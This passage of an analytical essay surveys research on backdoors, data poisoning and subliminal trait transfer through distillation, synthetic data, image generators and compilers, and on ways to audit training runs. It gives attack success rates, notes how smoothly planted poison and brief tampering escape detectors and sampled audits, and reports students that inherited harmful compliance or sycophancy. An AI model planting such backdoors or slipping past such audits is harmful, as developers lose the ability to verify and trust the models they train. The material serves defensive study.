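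In two of De Muri and colleagues' results, the student may have learned the backdoor's harmful behavior without needing the trigger. A Mistral student complied with 20.7% of harmful requests with the trigger and 21.1% without it, and a Qwen student complied with 63.3% and 45.3%. The backdoor may not explain the rates without the trigger, because distillation can weaken a model's refusals even when the teacher is clean. In the same study, Llama students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers about 20% of the time after training on mathematics, compared with about 10% after training on other data.

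In the other experiments, the trigger survived. Dubiński and colleagues' student models answered in French only when a female name was present, and the Gemma student that refused 85.5% of triggered requests refused only 4% of ordinary ones. A test that relied on the student losing the trigger would have missed both backdoors.

### Poison that spreads in readable text

*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* examines attackers who can only add examples to a model's training data (poisoning). If a developer later uses the poisoned model to generate synthetic data, usually little of the poison ends up in that data, because the developer asks ordinary questions that rarely touch on the poisoned topics. In the large public collections that the researchers examined, at most 0.24% of questions did. Some backdoors worked at least 95% of the time on a poisoned version of Llama 3 8B, yet their content appeared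 in no more than 0.45% of its synthetic answers. Adding more poison doesn't help the attacker, because the developer still chooses the questions.

The poison spreads if the attacker puts it inside answers to unrelated questions, because the model then learns to insert the same content whatever the subject. In three tests with planted opinions or false facts, the researchers altered 2% of the training examples, and in the versions that spread most, between 62% and 88% of the synthetic answers contained the planted content. This content became far more common in the new training data than in the old, whereas the owl preference faded as it passed from model to model.

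The planted text is also visible to anyone who reads the samples. One synthetic article about faint galaxies contained an abrupt claim that OpenAI is the best technology company. Another answer included the planted falsehood that the mathematical constant *e* is 3.14, followed by a note that this is the value of π. To spread a backdoor, the planted text must explicitly include both the trigger and the response. An automatic detector found 87% of crude insertions but only 29% of those that another model had worked smoothly into the text, and it wrongly flagged about 14% of clean samples. A person would probably be better than the detector at spotting the insertion in the galaxy article.

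In one test, a refusal backdoor that had worked every time on the poisoned model worked only 58% of the time when the attacker used poison designed to spread to the next model. Mixing in ordinary poisoned examples restored the backdoor in the poisoned model, but the researchers say this doesn't guarantee a strong backdoor in the next one.

### Image generators that supply training data

*Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on developers who use an image generator to produce extra training pictures for a classifier. An attacker trains the generator so that its pictures of one class, such as golf balls, contain a faint pattern. The pictures look right and have the correct labels, but the classifier learns to associate the pattern with golf balls and may then label any picture containing it as a golf ball.

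On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the researchers trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated images. The attack worked on 63% to 99.6% of marked test images, depending on the pattern, and the classifiers remained accurate on unmarked ones. A pattern of regular stripes worked as well through the generator as it did when the attacker poisoned the classifier's data directly. A pattern with finer detail worked 98.8% of the time with direct poisoning and 63.3% through the generator.

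Attackers can also alter an existing generator. Simply fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on marked images produced a backdoor that worked 2.5% of the time, but a modified procedure raised the success rate to 46.5%. Two standard defences applied to the classifier failed to remove or detect the backdoor.

The training data here contains the trigger, so the experiment doesn't show that a classifier can learn a trigger it has never encountered. According to the survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), evidence of this kind of spread also comes mostly from diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures step by step.

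### Does the student pass the backdoor on?

A student with the equivalent of Thompson's second Trojan horse, which did the copying, would pass the backdoor to its own students. Among these studies, only *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* tested this. In a short experiment over five generations, each model trained on synthetic data from the previous one. Ordinary poisoning lost much of its effect after the first model, while the spreading version stayed stable or became more effective. The spreading version therefore reproduces without further help from the attacker, but anyone who reads the training data can find it.

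The image experiment ends with the classifier, which produces labels rather than pictures. It could label pictures to train another classifier, but the results in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* suggest that an artificial pattern would rarely survive that step if the pictures were clean.

De Muri, Mansurov, Dubiński and their colleagues found that backdoors can pass through data that looks clean, but none of them trained a second student from the first, and neither did the "mango" experiment. The French backdoor that passed through numbers responded to its trigger 95.5% of the time in the teacher and 23.5% in the student, or about a quarter as often. If the rate fell to a quarter again at each later step, a second student would respond about 6% of the time and a third less than 2%. These estimates may be too low, since the owl lineages had their largest loss at the first step and lost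 only about a tenth at each later one. But those lineages carried a simple preference, and nobody has run a similar chain with a triggered backdoor.

Copying a model's weights preserves a backdoor more reliably than distillation does. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), backdoors already in a model survived extensive fine-tuning on completely clean data. But a developer can remove such a backdoor by starting again from a clean base model, whereas Thompson's came back even when the compiler was rebuilt from clean source code.

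Thompson's second Trojan horse also had a trigger: it acted only when the compiler was compiling itself. The spreading poison isn't limited in this way and appears in answers about galaxies. None of these experiments produced a backdoor that stays out of ordinary answers and copies itself only when the model is writing training data for a successor.

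## Open-1B: recomputing a training run and what it cannot show

Debian's rebuilders can show that a package came from its published source code. To show the same about a language model, an outsider would have to repeat its training and get the same weights, which normally fails even with the original code and data. In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a small language model whose training anyone can repeat exactly, one step at a time. Repeating the training rules out several kinds of tampering, but it doesn't rule out traits inherited from a teacher model.

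### Why the same recipe gives different weights

The main cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits, so they round after every addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and adds 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

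Real machines keep more digits but have the same problem. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Training consists largely of long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts in an order that depends on the hardware. An ordinary processor may add from one end to the other. The two results differ in their last digits, so the weights differ slightly. The next step starts from those weights, and the gap can grow over tens of thousands of steps.

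Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, but it only guarantees the same result on the same machine. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) lists other influences on the final weights, including software versions and how a cluster schedules its work. Under the Linux Foundation's strictest standard for open models, developers release 17 components, including the raw data and intermediate checkpoints. Hatta points out that even someone with all 17 couldn't count on getting identical weights.

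### One order for every sum

*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gensyn avoided this problem. Its software library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every type of chip. It also removes smaller differences between chips. For example, Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps makes all the other chips do the same. Each random number depends only on the seed (a starting value) and the number's position in the sequence.

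The data needed a fixed order too. In an ordinary cluster, changing the number of GPUs changes which examples the model trains on together. Open-1B instead has a single sequence of text windows, each 4,097 tokens long, which anyone can recompute from the seed and the list of data files. Adding a GPU changes which machine reads a window but not which training step uses it.

Open-1B has 1.6 billion weights, and Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens with 48 GPUs. After each of the 80,957 steps, the training program computed a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the numbers used to compute it changes. Gensyn published the hashes, the data, the training code and a full checkpoint for every hundredth step.

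To audit a step, one machine does the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn. It adds up their results in the same order as the cluster did, updates the weights and compares the hash. The machine can have an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor. When engineering problems interrupted the run, Gensyn had to restart from earlier checkpoints, and its engineers could use the hashes of the repeated steps to check each restart.

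At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, one of the cluster's GPUs would take about 15 minutes to recompute a typical step and more than two years to recompute the whole run, so the researchers want many volunteers to check different steps. Someone has to check every step. If Gensyn had slipped extra data into step 40,000, all the later steps would still be correct calculations from the altered weights, and only an auditor who recomputed step 40,000 would find a mismatch.

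The reproducible training software ran 5.2 times slower than standard software on 48 GPUs, or 6.7 times slower with a hash at every step. Gensyn limited the slowdown by doing most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which made the model slightly worse at predicting text. Partly because of the slowdown, Open-1B trained on only a tenth as many tokens as the similarly sized OLMo 2 1B. It averages 50.1 on ten standard tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B.

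### Checking training that somebody else carried out

Many companies rent the computers they train on, so they have to trust the owners to follow instructions. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, propose a check that doesn't require identical weights. The client splits the training into stretches of, say, 2,000 steps and sends some of them to several cloud companies at once. The servers all start from the same weights and use the same data. Honest servers return slightly different models because of rounding and random choices, while a server that adds a backdoor also trains its model on a second task.

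The client measures how differently each pair of models behaves, finds the tightest cluster of distances and assumes that it comes from the honest pairs. It then uses a statistical test to judge whether a given server belongs with the honest ones. In a trial on image classifiers, half the servers inserted their own backdoors, and the method identified 99.6% of those servers. Jia and colleagues compared behaviour rather than weights because an attacker could train a backdoored model to keep its weights close to those of a clean one.

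The method assumes that dishonest servers don't collude or insert the same backdoor. It can also miss a brief attack. If the client repeats 5 of 45 stretches and an attacker needs only one step, the chance of catching the attack is about 11%.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, return to exact comparison, for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. The provider records every step, saves regular checkpoints and seals the record with hashes. Only then does the auditor pick steps to recompute, so the provider can't tidy up just those. If *k* of *N* steps are false and the auditor picks *s* at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

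1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*),

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* items from *n*. For 10 picks out of 200 steps, that is 5% if one step is false and 41% if ten are.

To improve these odds, the auditor focuses on steps where the provider's figures are unusual, such as a sudden change in the error. This made audits 49% and 67% faster in two tests where the provider had changed the learning rate. It made them 38% slower when the provider had skipped some updates, because those steps didn't stand out. Xia and colleagues also chose the audit sizes behind these time savings knowing where the false steps were, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

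In a live trial on a model with 7 billion weights, they planted three faults in 100 steps. A random audit stopped after catching one of them, a false report about the size of an update. Targeted checks caught the other two. Recording increased training time by 13% to 50% for models of this size. This is far less than Open-1B's overhead, but the auditor needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider.

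### Compilers that add backdoors to models

A matching hash shows that the weights are right, but people don't run weights directly. A machine-learning compiler often turns the finished model into fast instructions for a particular chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor during this step. The backdoor is in neither the training data nor the weights, and the compiled model behaves normally until someone supplies the trigger. *ImpNet* opens with Thompson's lecture and concludes that developers need to trace every stage of a model's production, down to the hardware.

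Recompiling the same clean weights with the same compiler would reinsert the backdoor, just as rebuilding an app with an altered copy of Xcode did. But the backdoor doesn't copy itself into the next compiler, so recompiling with a clean compiler removes it. A machine-learning compiler is an ordinary program with source code, so diverse double-compiling (DDC), which rebuilds a compiler through an unrelated one and compares the binaries, should work on it if its build is deterministic.

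Compiling a model with two unrelated compilers and comparing the outputs is a weaker check, because testers are unlikely to hit on the trigger by chance. The outputs can also differ when neither compiler has been tampered with. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that unmodified compilers reorder the arithmetic, which can occasionally change a model's decision.

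Training software could be malicious too, and every Open-1B auditor uses the same software, RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues call proprietary. If RepOps contained code that altered the weights in the same way on every machine, the hashes would all match even though every copy of the model was compromised. Debian's rebuilders run a similar risk when they all install the same version of GCC.

The remedy would be a second library, written by other people with other tools, that follows the same rules for rounding and the order of operations. Because those rules fix every digit of the result, the two libraries should produce identical weights, much as two compilers lead to the same file in DDC. Hawkeye, a tool that Xia and colleagues mention, already provides some of the groundwork by reproducing an NVIDIA GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor.

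### An exact copy of the owl student

If Cloud and colleagues had trained their owl-loving student with RepOps and published the number lists, the code and the hashes, an auditor could repeat the training and match every hash. The auditor would then have a bit-for-bit copy of the student, with the same preference for owls, but the matching hashes would not reveal that preference.

The audit has proved that these number lists produced these weights. This rules out secret extra data, which matters because an attacker may need only a few examples to plant a backdoor. But if the trait came from the declared data, recomputing the run reproduces it. Xia and colleagues exclude this case from the attacks they try to detect. Donaghy and colleagues accept that an audit doesn't remove biases, but write that it lets an auditor "be absolutely certain which biases may be present". This is too optimistic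 when a model wrote the data, because reviewers in the owl experiment could see every number and still couldn't find any sign of owls.

Developers could also make the teacher's writing reproducible. An auditor could then confirm that the named teacher, given the published requests, wrote the training data. This would catch anyone who secretly swapped in another teacher, and it would tell testers which model to examine. The named teacher may still have the trait, though, perhaps from a teacher of its own. Even if auditors verified every earlier generation in the same way, the trait could have passed through all of them.

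### What a counterpart to DDC would need

Exact recomputation repeats the whole process with the same teacher. DDC works because it replaces the suspect tool with an unrelated one. For a student model, the suspect history looks like this:

```
data = generate(requests, teacher)
student = train(base, data)
```

A tester could replace the teacher with an unrelated one, train a second student from the same base model and compare the two students, but they would never match bit for bit. Two correct compilers work from the same source code, which determines what their output must do, but two good teachers share no such text. If both teachers are asked to explain photosynthesis, they will write different but acceptable explanations, and the students will end up with different weights.

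The tester would have to compare what the students do, or what happens inside them, and decide how much difference is too much. Wheeler valued exact matches because they avoid this judgement.

In the work on rented servers, Jia and colleagues could recognise a suspicious difference because all the servers had the same data and starting weights, so they knew how much honest runs differ. Students of different teachers will also differ in style, skill and factual errors, which could easily hide a slight preference or a rarely used backdoor. A tester might train students from, say, ten unrelated teachers to measure how far apart they normally are, but nobody yet knows what distance should count as a pass.

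Ten unrelated teachers are hard to find because many models descend from the same few popular ones. If most of the ten had learned from the same earlier model, they might all pass on its trait, and the suspect student would look normal. The comparison would also miss a trait already in the base model, because both students start from that model and would both show the trait.

Behaviour that appears only after a trigger is the hardest to detect. DDC detects Thompson's backdoor without anyone typing `codenih`, since a difference anywhere in the file is enough. Comparing models' behaviour reveals a difference only on the questions the tester thinks to ask. Comparing their internals might help, but the tester would need to know which of the many differences matter.

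### Recovering the teacher's prompt from its data

Other researchers examine the data or the student directly, without a second teacher to compare against. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the data. If a teacher got its trait from a system prompt, they reason, that prompt should explain the data better than any other. For a candidate prompt *s*, the base model's average error in predicting the teacher's replies is

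*L*(*s*) = *H* + KL(*s*),

where *H* is the same for every prompt and KL(*s*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities under the teacher's prompt and under *s*. The divergence is zero for the teacher's own prompt and, under mild conditions, positive for every other one. In principle the data therefore identify the prompt.

Searching through all possible prompts is infeasible, so their method, SALVE, first adjusts 128 lists of numbers that stand in for the words of a system prompt until the model predicts the data as well as possible. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt in words. Because the answers are unreliable, SALVE builds the prompt sentence by sentence. It generates 64 candidates in each round and carries the four that best predict the data into the next.

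The researchers ran SALVE on number lists from Qwen teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. It identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 7 of 20 for the best earlier method. Seven others never identified the animal. One prompt that SALVE recovered described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". These results are an advance on the failed attempts in the owl experiment.

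SALVE also detected traits in data that had barely affected the student. Llama models trained on such lists in the usual way showed almost no preference. But the same data gave Llama students the preference when Hu and colleagues trained only the part of the network that represents the input words, or added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt. So data may be unsafe for the next student even if the current one seems clean.

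The method was much less reliable when the teachers got their trait from a steering vector. In about a third of those runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but then replaced it with a more general one that fitted the data better. A single prompt can describe only the strongest effects of a dataset, and it may include invented details. One recovered prompt correctly suggested a model that flatters its users, but it also contained an unrelated warning about carbohydrates. Hu and colleagues have tried SALVE only on datasets that researchers built to carry a trait, so its success rate on ordinary training data is unknown.

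### Looking for what the weight changes have in common

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* starts from the student's weights. Its method, STIFLE, needs data from the same teacher on several tasks. The researchers used ten, including number lists, code, lists of names and summaries of news stories. They trained a separate copy of the base model on each and recorded how its weights changed. They assumed that a trait changes the weights in much the same way every time, while the changes from useful skills vary with the task.

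For example, suppose three tasks change the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of some skill. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. STIFLE divides each average by the variance of the three values, which measures how much they spread. The variances are 0.02 and 10.7, which gives 50 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill. The result now points almost entirely towards the trait, although nobody had to specify the trait in advance.

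In the published results for owls and butterflies on five tasks, subtracting the right amount of this component removed the preference without harming the student's performance on the task. Subtracting several times that amount made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so a tester could identify the trait without knowing what to look for.

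STIFLE always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find, and a person has to interpret it. The researchers tested it only on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B with low-rank adapters. They left triggered backdoors to future work, and those could well violate the assumption that a trait shows up in every task. Even simple preferences don't always meet it. A preference for whales passed through news summaries almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did.

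### A test that works on one model and fails on the next

Neither method gives a tester a score above which a student is safe. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) looked for such a threshold and explained why it is hard to find. One candidate score, which a developer can calculate before training, compares the direction of the student's first training step with the direction in which the teacher's weights moved when the teacher acquired its trait.

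Madl scored this test by the chance that it ranks a case where the trait passes above one where it doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The test scored 0.997 on the small network that learns digits from noise, 0.94 on a Pythia model and 0.49 on a Qwen model. On Qwen, it missed 70% of the transfers even with a threshold loose enough to flag 20% of the harmless cases. A developer who set the threshold on the digit network and relied on it for Qwen would have certified dangerous data as safe.

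Checking the finished student worked better for simple traits. A scan for words that had become more probable in the student than in the base model scored above 0.99 on traits that came down to a single word. It failed on sycophancy, tested here as agreement with a user's false claims. Madl trained a student on a sycophantic teacher's probabilities but left out words of agreement and correction. The student still acquired 63% of the teacher's effect, and in two families of models none of the four audits Madl tried detected the behaviour. The requests in this experiment contained factual claims, so the data was more closely related to the trait than a list of numbers would be. Even so, sycophancy is closer to what developers worry about than a favourite animal is.

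### Training without a teacher

The Guix developers avoided the problem of inherited compilers by starting from a seed that a person can read. The equivalent for a model would be to start from random weights and use no text from other models. Open-1B already starts from random weights, which a public procedure generates from the number 42, so it can't have inherited anything through them.

Open-1B's training data are harder to vouch for because about 80% of the text comes from the web, where people have been posting the output of language models for years. A developer could use only text from before such models were common, much as Wheeler suggests using an old compiler for DDC. But the model would know nothing about recent events, and the developer would lose the synthetic data that now makes up for a shortage of human writing.

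Excluding model-written text may not be enough, because models also select training data. Hu and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a small OLMo model only selected data. It scored 740,000 existing pairs of better and worse answers and kept the 25,000 that best fit a prompt telling it to be sycophantic, or one telling it to be evil. Five student models trained on the selected pairs became more sycophantic or more misaligned, including four unrelated to the selecting model. Trained classifiers selected most of Open-1B's web text for quality. Nothing suggests that they passed on a trait, but building a strictly clean seed would require avoiding such classifiers or tracing their ancestry as well.

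No one can read all of this seed either. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 2,000 years to get through Open-1B's training text. Human authors can plant things in that text too, and automatic filters would have to find them.

A clean model could still serve as the unrelated teacher in a counterpart to DDC, but it would have to be a capable one. A primitive compiler is enough for DDC because the suspect compiler's source code specifies everything the next binary has to do, whereas a teacher model has to supply the knowledge the student needs. Open-1B solves 1.5% of the problems in a standard test of school mathematics, so it could not write the training examples for a student meant to solve nearly all of them.
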